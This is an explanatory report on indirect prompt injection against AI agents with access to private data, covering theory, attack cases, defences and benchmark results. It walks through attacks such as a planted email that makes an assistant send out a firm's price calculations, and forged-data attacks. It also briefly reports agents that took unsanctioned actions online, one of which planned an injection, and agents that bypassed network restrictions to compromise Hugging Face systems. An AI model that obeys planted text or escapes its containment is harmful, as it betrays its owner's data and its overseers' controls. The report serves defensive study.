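# Prompt injection against AI agents with access to private data and infrastructure, and why security teams have been slow to act

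## What prompt injection is and when it endangers an agent's owner

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker places text where the model will read it, such as in an email, web page, support ticket or shared document, and the text causes the model to act against the wishes of its user or the software's developer. If the software only translates or summarises, the attack produces a wrong translation or a slanted summary. The damage grows when the model can open files, send messages or change settings on someone's behalf.

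Developers call a model with such powers an agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system that observes its surroundings, keeps track of them over several exchanges, carries out plans, and changes its surroundings by using tools or messaging other agents. A tool is any function that the surrounding software runs at the model's request, such as searching a mailbox, running a command on a computer or making a payment.

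### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one used by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software around the model first assembles a block of text containing the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the computer, and the user's request. It sends this text to the model, which replies with either a message to the user or a request to run a tool, for instance to show the contents of a file. If the reply is a tool request, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the text, and sends all of it back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message to the user. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the text sent for the user's next request includes the history of the earlier ones.

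A model's context is everything it has before it at one time, so a file that a tool returns lands in the same context as the developer's instructions and the user's request. Codex labels each message with a role, and system and developer messages take priority over the user's. But the labels only indicate how much weight the model should give a passage. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in a December 2025 article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

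The text that tools return is also supposed to influence what an agent does next. A programming agent is working as intended when it changes course after reading an error message, or when it finds a project's test instructions in a file and follows them. Attackers use the same channel to give the agent their own instructions.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is direct when the hostile text is in the user's own message, and indirect when it is in material the agent fetches. In the indirect case, the user may be innocent.

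The direct form came to public notice in September 2022, when Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, would abandon a translation job if the passage for translation told it to write something else. Longer warnings in the developer's instructions did not help. The next day the software developer Simon Willison proposed a name for the attack, by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, also recorded what followed within the week: a recruitment company released a Twitter bot built on GPT-3, and strangers made it post nonsense and threats. (The term itself is slightly older. Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user who had written of "a prompt-injection attack" that May.)

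Nobody lost private data to the recruitment bot. A few months later, in *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) examined what happens when someone other than the user writes the prompt. They planted text in sources that a model would later retrieve, and changed the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications built on GPT-4. They also described how data could be stolen by an assistant that reads instructions in an email, looks up personal data and sends it off, with no human involved. The experiments showed that this kind of attack was possible on models of early 2023, but they don't measure how often a model of late 2026 would act on such text.

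In a simple example of indirect prompt injection, a company has a model score job applications, and a candidate hides a sentence in their CV asking for a high score. David C points out that the candidate can do this without access to the company's system. The same effect can occur without malice. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025), a collection of posts from several years, describes a chatbot that answered a question about the meaning of life in the voice of a gerbil after it searched some software documentation and retrieved a sample prompt that called for a witty gerbil.

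An agent often should act on what it reads, so a good definition of prompt injection has to depend on what authority the text has. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes indirect injection as outside text that influences an agent beyond the authority granted to that text. For example, an assistant may properly use an invoice to learn how much a firm owes and by what date, but an instruction in the invoice to open the payroll would exceed the invoice's authority.

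Some attacks are still hard to classify. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to run an attacker's code. Willison (2026), in *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, first classified this as prompt injection, then accepted a reader's correction that the model had never followed a planted instruction and that the attack was in the files around it. Anyone who counts prompt injection incidents has to decide whether to include such cases.

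### Jailbreaking, and agents in the hands of attackers

In jailbreaking, the user tries to get a model to produce something its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the action may be an ordinary one, such as forwarding a spreadsheet, that becomes theft when a stranger requests it instead of the owner.

In March 2024, Willison distinguished prompt injection from jailbreaking. By his definition, prompt injection requires a prompt that combines a developer's trusted text with someone else's untrusted text, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety training and filters. He conceded that the two overlap a good deal, because many chat products impose their safety rules through a developer's prompt, and a user who overrides that prompt does both at once. Direct injection is generally close to jailbreaking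 for this reason.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, and MITRE, which maintains a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, both class jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, as Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes. Using one term for both causes practical problems. A developer who thinks prompt injection means getting a model to give rude or dangerous answers may conclude that it only embarrasses the model maker. Willison (2025) reports in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this mistake is frequent. A buyer may install a filter trained on requests for weapon recipes and find that it lets through a polite request to forward a file. A security manager who says in a survey that the company tests for prompt injection could mean either kind of attack.

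Prompt injection is also confused with attackers' use of agents as hacking tools. In those attacks, the agent works for the criminal, and the victim may own no AI. Chu's survey leaves human misuse of AI, such as writing malware or automating fraudulent email, to a separate literature, but it cites Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign as confirmation that attackers exploit weaknesses in agents. The spies in that campaign operated the agent themselves, so the campaign is poor evidence about the danger to people who own agents.

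Agents can also attack outsiders without a criminal directing them. Willison relates that in July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at two hacking exercises with internet access switched on, and found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet. One agent planned a prompt injection against other people's programming agents. For the owners of those agents, it would have been an ordinary indirect injection, except that an AI agent wrote it. The unsanctioned actions of the institute's own agents are a separate problem, which better defences against planted text would not have solved.

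### The confused deputy

Computer scientists described the underlying situation long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, alongside the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the debugging output overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write in that directory.

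According to Hardy, the compiler failed because it ran with authority from both the company and the user but could not specify which one it was using when it opened a file, even though no line of code was wrong by itself. He proposed using a "capability", which both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would then write debugging output only through a capability that the user had given it, and this user had none for the billing file.

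An agent with access to its owner's mail and files is in the same position as the compiler. It holds the owner's authority, and anything it reads can contain requests. The large difference, according to David C, is that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, whereas a language model is "inherently confusable", so its owner can only make an attack less likely and limit the harm. He measures the harm by asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger may not search the company's files, so a model reading a stranger's email may not either. The rule makes assistants less convenient, since people buy them largely to connect their mail with everything else.

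### Three conditions for data theft

Owners can apply Willison's test for exposure to data theft without knowing how the model works internally. An agent is exposed if it can access private data, reads untrusted content (text that an outsider could have written), and can send data out (exfiltration).

In a hypothetical case, a building firm gives its office manager an assistant that can read her mailbox, search the firm's shared files and send email. She asks it to summarise her new messages, which include a stranger's enquiry about a loft conversion. Part of the enquiry is addressed to the assistant instead of her. When the assistant opens the messages, the stranger's text enters the model's context alongside her request. If the model treats that part as an instruction, it searches the shared files, finds the firm's price calculations and emails them to the stranger. It then writes the summary,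 which mentions an enquiry about a loft conversion. The manager had authorised every tool the assistant used, and the attack didn't require her to click on anything.

The shared files and the mailbox contain information worth stealing. If the assistant could see only a public enquiries form, the stranger could still spoil the summary or make the firm send a foolish message, but would have no calculations to steal.

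Attackers reach an assistant through untrusted content. An assistant that read only documents written by the firm's own staff would never encounter an attacker's text. Exposure to untrusted content is hard to remove, because reading mail from strangers is much of what an office manager wants help with, and anyone who knows the address can write to it. Shared folders also fill up with documents from outsiders, such as suppliers' quotations and applicants' CVs.

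The figures can leak because the assistant can send email. Without that ability, the planted text may still lead the model to open the calculations and distort the summary, but only the manager would see the figures. This protection requires blocking other routes as well as email. A request to a website can carry data in its address, and so can an image that loads automatically or a link that the user clicks. Willison adds that an assistant under an attacker's influence might persuade its user to send the data out manually.

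Even so, removing an agent's ability to send data out usually sacrifices less usefulness than removing either of the other two conditions. Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for this reason. The setting, which began to reach ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI states that the mode does not block planted instructions in the material ChatGPT reads, and that these can still affect an answer. Its security chief recommended the mode for people at elevated risk and acknowledged that it makes ChatGPT less useful. Willison inferred that ChatGPT's default settings lack robust protection against a determined data thief.

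Prompt injection endangers an agent's owner only when the agent meets all the conditions, which can happen without anyone intending it. Many agents accept add-on tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, and an agent may come to meet them all when a user adds a mail tool and later a file tool. The agent's maker cannot check every combination. Codex, for example, confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area of the computer, but Bolin notes that tools from other sources must enforce their own limits.

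The test shows whether an agent is exposed, but not how likely a loss is. An agent can meet all three conditions and run for years without loss if its model rarely acts on planted text or nobody attacks it. The test also covers only theft, a gap that Willison acknowledged when Meta published its "Agents Rule of Two" in October 2025. Meta's rule widens the private data condition to "sensitive systems or private data" and the external communication condition to include the power to change something. Under the rule, until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in one session, and an agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable check. Willison liked the rule but objected that untrusted content and the power to change things can cause harm without the third property. A Meta researcher replied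 that any system that matters counts as sensitive, so an agent with only those two properties can act only where little is at stake. Meta relabelled its two-property combinations from "safe" to "lower risk".

An injection can harm an agent's owner even if the attacker learns nothing about the owner and gains no permissions. In a study by Wang and colleagues, a seller controlled only the text about its own product, and planted instructions there for a shopper's assistant to read. The assistant then used the shopper's private data to tailor its sales pitch, without passing that data to the seller. With GPT-5 as the assistant and six language models playing the shoppers, the instructions raised shoppers' approval rate for the product by 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. Real customers may be harder to steer than simulated ones.

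### Security teams and the CVE catalogue

The term "security teams" covers several kinds of staff responsible for dealing with prompt injection. Analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) watch an organisation's systems for signs of attack and respond to them. If the building firm had a SOC, its analysts would see an authorised assistant open a file and send an email. Application security staff review software before and after it goes into use, and they can refuse to let the assistant send email. The chief information security officer sets priorities, spends the budget and accepts whatever risk remains. Product security staff at the vendor receive reports from outside researchers and get the product changed.

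Security officers differ in how much they know about prompt injection and how much they can do about it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, called it "a frontier, unsolved security problem" in an October 2025 post that Willison reproduces. A customer's security officer may know far less about it and has no say over how OpenAI trains its models. David C tells security teams to treat prompt injection as a lasting risk that no product or appliance can fully remove, and to log what the model reads, what it writes and which tools it calls.

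Security teams base much of their ordinary work on the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, a public list of known software flaws. Each entry gives one flaw an identifier, so that the researcher who found it, the vendor who fixes it and the customer who installs the fix can be sure they mean the same one. They compare the catalogue with the software they run and patch what matches. This works best for flaws that a new version removes. If a vendor fixes an assistant on its own servers, the customer has nothing to install. And an agent that an employee has built from individually sound tools can meet all of Willison's conditions even though no part of it has a flaw that a CVE entry would describe.

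## Theory: why language models do not reliably separate instructions from data

An agent built from individually sound tools can still obey a stranger's email, because the weakness is in how the language model handles text. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved material reach the model as one sequence of tokens.
2. The model learned from examples, during training, which parts of such a sequence to act on.
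3. No rule outside the model enforces what it learned.
4. Text that resembles an instruction can therefore have the effect of one, whoever wrote it.

### One sequence of tokens

The model first converts each token, which is a word or a piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that this conversion does not depend on who wrote the token. The word "send" becomes the same numbers in a developer's instructions as in a stranger's email. The model's later calculations combine information from every position in the sequence to produce its next tool call.

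Role labels help only to the extent that the model has learned to act on them. To test how far that learning goes, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a passage's label from a model's internal activity. They used the same web text under each of five labels, so the probes could only pick up the effect of the label itself.

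The researchers then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening that included passages of the model's own reasoning. On average, the probes gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the entire conversation labelled as the user's text. The passages' style affected the results more than their labels did. In a further 1,000 simulated attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where they measured the most.

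The gardening test used a fairly small open model, and a newer one may track labels better. But the result fits the premise that models learn to separate instructions from data as a tendency, which can fail when a passage's style conflicts with its label.

### How much the proof establishes

Pant and colleagues also offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible inside such a model. Imagine an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a passage and has to guess whether the passage came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally common, the lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

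$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}\bigr)$$

TV, the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text, ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. At 0, the observer can do no better than guess at random. At 0.98, the observer is wrong once in a hundred guesses, and the error reaches zero only at 1.

Instructions and emails use many of the same words, so they certainly overlap at the level of single tokens. But a model decides using representations that also reflect the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that these overlap too. The probe results make this assumption plausible for the models that Ye and colleagues tested. The proof also relies on the fact that a finite set of training examples cannot guarantee that the model will treat every version of a message alike,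 because anyone can reword or re-encode it in endlessly many ways.

The theorem does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate channels, models whose internal structure stops untrusted text from reaching the parts that make decisions, or agents in which a separate program decides whether a tool call goes ahead. Developers can build this last kind of agent around an existing model.

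### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language in which programs put questions to databases. Suppose a bookshop's website lets visitors search by author, and a careless programmer builds each query by pasting the visitor's text between quotation marks:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'`

This works for Austen, but a visitor who types O'Brien gets an error message. The database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name, so it reads "O" as the author and "Brien" as part of the command, even though the whole name is data. In SQL injection, an attacker deliberately enters text that the database will read as part of a valid command.

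Programmers prevent it with a parameterised query. The program first sends the database a query with a gap in it:

`SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?`

The database first works out the structure of the query, which is one table, one column and one comparison with a value still to come. The program then supplies "O'Brien" separately. Because the structure is already fixed, the database can only compare the text with the authors' names in that column, whatever the text contains, so it never has to recognise an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise credits parameterised queries, rather than better recognition of malicious queries, with solving SQL injection.

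The developer of an agent has no equivalent of SQL's separate slot for data. They can write "summarise the text between these marks" and put an email between the marks, but no earlier stage fixes what the model will do. The model computes every token of its output from everything before it, including the email. SQL also has a grammar that lets a parser tell commands from values, while English grammar doesn't make that distinction.

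This difference is why David C of the National Cyber Security Centre calls the comparison dangerous. He reports that many colleagues with experience in web security assume the two attacks are alike, which would lead them to expect a complete fix like parameterised queries. In his view there may never be one, because inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". He describes filters, special training and markers around data as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always find another wording. He advises using ordinary, predictable software to limit what the system can do, and considering not using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable.

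Other specialists still compare prompt injection to SQL injection but give similar advice. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and elsewhere, groups the two with older attacks in which a computer ran data as code. It recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing security around it. The two camps disagree mostly about what defenders will infer from the word "injection".

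In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security and a contributor to OWASP, told the Infosecurity Europe conference that prompt injection remained an unsolved architectural problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), he attributed it to models processing all their input as a single token sequence, and said that no reliable mechanism enforces privilege boundaries between a developer's prompt, a user's query and the content an agent retrieves.

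### A formal definition

Researchers need a definition precise enough to test against. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, start from the context that the model has before it at step $t$ of its work:

$$H_t = (s,\; t_u,\; a_{1:t-1},\; o_{1:t-1})$$

Here $s$ is the developer's standing instructions, $t_u$ is the user's task, $a_{1:t-1}$ are the agent's actions so far, and $o_{1:t-1}$ are its observations, meaning what its tools have returned. The attacker cannot change the instructions, the user's task or the past actions, but can place text, $d_{\mathrm{adv}}$, in a source that the agent will consult. When the agent consults that source, a clean observation $o_t$ becomes a contaminated one, $o'_t$, which stays in the context for every later step.

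The planted text asks for the attacker's task, $t_{\mathrm{adv}}$. The whole record of the agent's run is $\tau'$, and $\Phi$ is a test that returns 1 if the run accomplished a given task and 0 if it did not. The attack succeeds when

$$\Phi_{t_{\mathrm{adv}}}(\tau') = 1$$

and the attack success rate is the share of runs in which this happens.

In the case of the building firm, $t_u$ is the manager's request for a summary of her messages, $d_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the part of the enquiry that addresses the assistant, and $t_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is sending out the price calculations. The manager also receives her summary, so $\Phi_{t_u}(\tau') = 1$ as well, and no failed task alerts her to the attack. An assistant that stopped work at anything suspicious would score 0 on both tests. It would keep the calculations safe, but any stranger could stop it from working. Refusing is enough against a jailbreak,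 but under indirect injection the model has to ignore one part of a message and use the rest.

This definition assumes that the planted text has no authority to set the agent's task, but the text alone may not show whether it does. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) give the example of a document with an instruction to send the completed report to an address below. The agent should treat that sentence as content if the user wanted a summary, but follow it if the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions. So even a tool that detected instructions perfectly would not reliably identify attacks.

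### False data

An attacker may not need an instruction. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that requests a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The statement about approval is a claim, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether it is true.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) applies the test of authority to claims as well, so some lies that reach an agent are not injections. If the user asks what reason a buyer gave for a refund, the buyer's email is the right source, even if the buyer is lying. But if the user has told the agent to decide the refund from the shop's own records, a false claim in the email that changes the decision is an injection.

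In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues examine a related attack, in which planted text passes for information that the agent has good reason to trust. They divide an agent's context into instructions $I$, trusted data $D_T$ and untrusted data $D_U$. When an agent fetches an email, the sender's address is trusted because the mail service supplies it, while the body is untrusted because the sender can write anything there. The attacker adds text $D_A$ to the untrusted part. In ordinary instruction injection, the model responds as if $D_A$ belonged to $I$, whereas in agent data injection it responds as if $D_A$ belonged to $D_T$, for example as if a colleague had sent a stranger's message.

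A language model can misread the layout of a record because it infers where each field begins and ends from what the text resembles, much as it infers who is speaking. A conventional program would not make this mistake, because it follows exact rules about those boundaries.

Choi and colleagues asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all released in the second half of 2025, simple questions about records such as emails, calendars and web pages. The models returned the attacker's false data in 31% to 43% of the attacks on records in a common data format, and in 33% to 100% of those on web pages. The researchers then tested GPT-5.2 as an agent in a simulated office, comparing instruction injections with data injections. With no added defence, 0.2% of 935 instruction injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of 108 data injections. An input filter flagged about a third of the instruction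 injections but none of the data injections.

Outside the simulation, the researchers also misled three programming agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) and three browsing agents. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the researchers' reports. The programming agents asked the user's permission before acting, but this gave little protection because they used the false data to justify the action. A fourth browsing agent, ChatGPT Atlas, resisted because it gave the parts of a page random identifiers that an attacker could not predict.

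The 0.2% comes from tests on a fixed list of known attacks, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was immune to planted instructions. Even so, the two figures show that training had taught the model to resist one kind of attack but left it vulnerable to the other.

Perfect separation of instructions from data would therefore not be enough. An agent whose model never followed instructions found in data could still pay the wrong person because of a forged approval, while following only its user's instructions.

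Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed policy can avoid this problem. For any action a defender blocks, an attacker can invent circumstances that would make it proper, and a defender who rejects all such claims will reject the true ones too. The argument applies to an agent that has to decide from the text it is given. If the firm keeps a register of approvals that outsiders cannot write to, the agent can check claims against it. The check takes time, and somebody has to maintain the register.

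### People are fooled too

Employees also fall for forged emails, and firms keep employing them, so it seems unfair to demand perfection from software.

Firms cope because they don't rely on the clerk's judgement alone. Large payments need a second signature, and staff confirm a change of bank details by calling a number already on file. The comparison supports putting similar limits on an agent, but it doesn't support using an agent without them.

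Some of these controls also work less well for agents than for people. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Fogel described attacks in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent already had permission to do everything the attacker needed. In other attacks he described, the agent's own output changed the limits that were supposed to contain it. An attacker can also practice on a copy of a widely sold model before approaching any victim, which a con artist cannot do with a particular clerk.

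### Training may make failures rare enough

Other security measures also fail sometimes, so a low enough failure rate might be acceptable. Training lowers that rate. Depending on the model, between 0% and 10% of attacks that adapted to the agent's responses succeeded against the agents that He and colleagues trained. The agents remained nearly as useful as they were before training.

Whether such a rate is low enough depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 500 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent. A message that failed once may keep failing, but an attacker who sees why it failed can improve the next one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures, but does not prove, that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model.

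Training against injections can also make a model more likely to act on text it should treat as data. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian told an email assistant only to summarise messages, some of which invited it to reply. A standard Llama model sent a reply in roughly half the cases, while a version with extra training against injections did so in more than 85%.

A small failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check, but the owner of an agent that can empty an account needs to know what happens when the model fails.

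### Limits outside the model

The most promising defense is to assume that the model will sometimes obey the attacker and to limit the harm that can result. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six ways to do this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less useful.

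The strictest design is the action selector. The model responds to a customer's request by choosing an action from a fixed list, such as sending a link to the latest order, and never receives the result. Text planted in the order therefore can't affect the model, but the assistant also can't answer questions about what the order contains.

Under plan-then-execute, the model plans its actions before reading anything untrusted. If a user asks the assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans two steps, reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, although it can still alter what the email says. The assistant also can't change its plan when it finds something unexpected, and much of what people want from an agent is the ability to work out what to do next as it goes.

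Other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that acts. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model reads each document and may return only a tightly restricted answer, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause only its own misclassification, but any detail outside the permitted answer is lost. The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass along the quarantined model's answer but cannot read it, so it cannot base its next decision on the contents.

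Code-then-execute takes this further by having the model write its whole plan as a computer program. In context minimisation, which mainly protects against hostile users, the software deletes the user's original wording once the model has turned it into something else, such as a database query. The wording then can't manipulate the model into offering a discount when it writes the reply, but the model also loses any nuance in the original question.

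CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines code-then-execute with a record of where each piece of data came from. The model writes a program from the user's request. Separate software runs it, labels each value with its source and checks every tool call against a policy. In the schedule example, the boss's address came from the user, so the policy allows the email. An address copied from a calendar entry would carry a different label, and the policy could forbid sending anything to it.

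In strict mode, CaMeL stopped all 108 data injections that Choi and colleagues tried, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% without the defense. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss of about 20% in its own tests, with the agent processing about five times as many tokens.

When a security policy relies on trust labels, much of the lost usefulness comes from how the labels spread. If a model writes a paragraph from several sources, nobody can tell which source shaped which words, so the paragraph has to carry the labels of all of them. After a few steps, almost everything counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks legitimate work.

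Limits enforced outside the model are also software and can have faults. CaMeL's normal mode let through 23.1% of the data injections, partly because a programming error dropped some of the labels. Someone also has to write the policy, and a rule such as "do not share sensitive data" is too vague for a program to check.

A more capable agent may also find gaps that its designers missed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents, during internal training and evaluation, used a shared software package service to get around network restrictions and then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. No outsider had planted instructions, but an agent acting on an attacker's text could have used the same gap. The paper attributes the failure to incomplete enforcement, not to the principle of containment.

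The designs work best for agents with a narrow job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. An owner who wants firm protection has to decide in advance what the agent will never need to do.

### How often attacks succeed

None of these arguments shows how often attackers try prompt injection or how often it works. The formula from Pant and colleagues allows for an error once in ten passages or once in ten million. Researchers have to measure the success rate because it depends on the model, the task and the attacker's effort. The frequency of attempts depends on what attackers stand to gain and whether they have an easier way to get it, which no theorem about language models can settle.

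## Controlled tests: how often agents obey planted text and which defences help

Researchers measure how often an agent obeys planted text by attacking it in an imitation workplace. They write emails, files or web pages, plant an instruction in them, and give an agent with access to them an ordinary job. When the agent finishes, a program checks whether it carried out the planted instruction. To test the building firm's assistant, a researcher would fill a mailbox with invented messages, hide a hostile instruction in the loft enquiry, ask for a summary, and then check whether the price calculations are in a dummy outbox.

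The researcher also has to check whether the agent did its ordinary job, because an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score for security. The result also depends on how the test defines the forbidden action. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) counted a theft only when the exact records reached the attacker's own email address. If the agent sent them to a wrong address, the attack counted as a failure, even though the records would still have leaked.

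Researchers commonly use AgentDojo, a set of such tests from 2024, to measure both attacks and defences. Its tools are simulated functions, so an agent that calls one to delete a file does not delete a real file. Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that tests of this kind cannot measure a defence that works inside the operating system. Their own test set, ORBIT, has agents run real commands and records what the operating system does as a result. Other successors to AgentDojo use longer tasks, or attacks that have already worked against recent models.

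### What recent tests found

The largest public trial was a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attempted 272,000 attacks against 13 leading models. Across 41 scenarios, the agents called tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. About 3.2% of the attacks (8,648) succeeded. Some succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

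Those percentages are averages across all participants, including people whose attacks never worked, so a skilled attacker would do better. Attacks that worked on one model didn't always work on another. The researchers published 95 that had worked against Qwen, a Chinese model, but not against any of the closed models in the competition.

Gray Swan then turned the competition's best attacks into a fixed test, in partnership with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. The test has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models. The attacks are designed to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money.

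Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the test report published with the model in September, reports that an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against it with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen. For the slightly older Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4% and 4.8%. Attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came when it was operating a computer through the screen.

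Anthropic sells the models that did best, so its choice of which models to compare matters. It left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because participants had tailored their attacks to those models and including them would have been unfair. The comparison may still be uneven, because Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection but tested rival models through their public services, which may have had such protections.

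PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers newer models. PromptArmor sells security products too, so it benefits if buyers think agents are vulnerable. *FrontierBreach* builds on GDPval, a collection of professional tasks, and adds attacks modelled on ones PromptArmor's own researchers had found. An agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy while an attacker tries to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with a system.

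The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against its Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The rates were much higher for Beam 1.0, an American model, at 72.9%, and xAI's Grok 4.5, at 91.4%. The average over the first 21 models tested was 34.9%. The margins of error, 2.2 percentage points for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4.2 for Fable 5.2, suggest roughly 200 scored results per model, which is enough to distinguish those two models but not neighbours in the ranking.

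Results from the two tests agree for slightly older models. In FrontierBreach, Anthropic's Opus 5 obeyed planted text 10.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 33.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Google and OpenAI have since outperformed Anthropic on this test.

Newer models often resist prompt injection better than their predecessors, but not reliably. Grok 4.7 obeyed planted text 33.3% of the time, far less than Grok 4.5, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did so 50.0% of the time, up from 31.4% for its predecessor, Kimi K3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but Fable 5.2 did no better than Opus 5 in FrontierBreach. A company that upgrades its agent's model therefore has to test the agent again.

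### Why one model scores both 0% and 91%

Published rates differ so much partly because studies tested different models, but the results for Claude Opus 5 alone cover almost the whole range.

| Test of Claude Opus 5 | Protections specific to prompt injection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing, fixed attacks | Full | 0% |
| Operating a computer, trained attacker | None | 0.18% |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, one attempt | None | 0.4% |
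| Web browsing, fixed attacks | None | 2.09% |
| Programming, earlier trained attacker | None | 2.68% |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks, within 15 attempts | None | 4.8% |
| FrontierBreach | Not part of the comparison | 10.0% |
| Programming, stronger trained attacker | Input filter | 18.21% |
| Programming, stronger trained attacker | None | 90.93% |

All the rows except FrontierBreach come from Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1. Those rows give figures for Opus 5 with time to reason before answering.

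The attacker's skill affects the success rate most. The two programming tests without a filter used the same 40 scenarios and the same model, Opus 5. Both used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its successes and failures. Gray Swan trained the second version for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. The first result alone might have suggested that Opus 5 was nearly safe as a programming agent.

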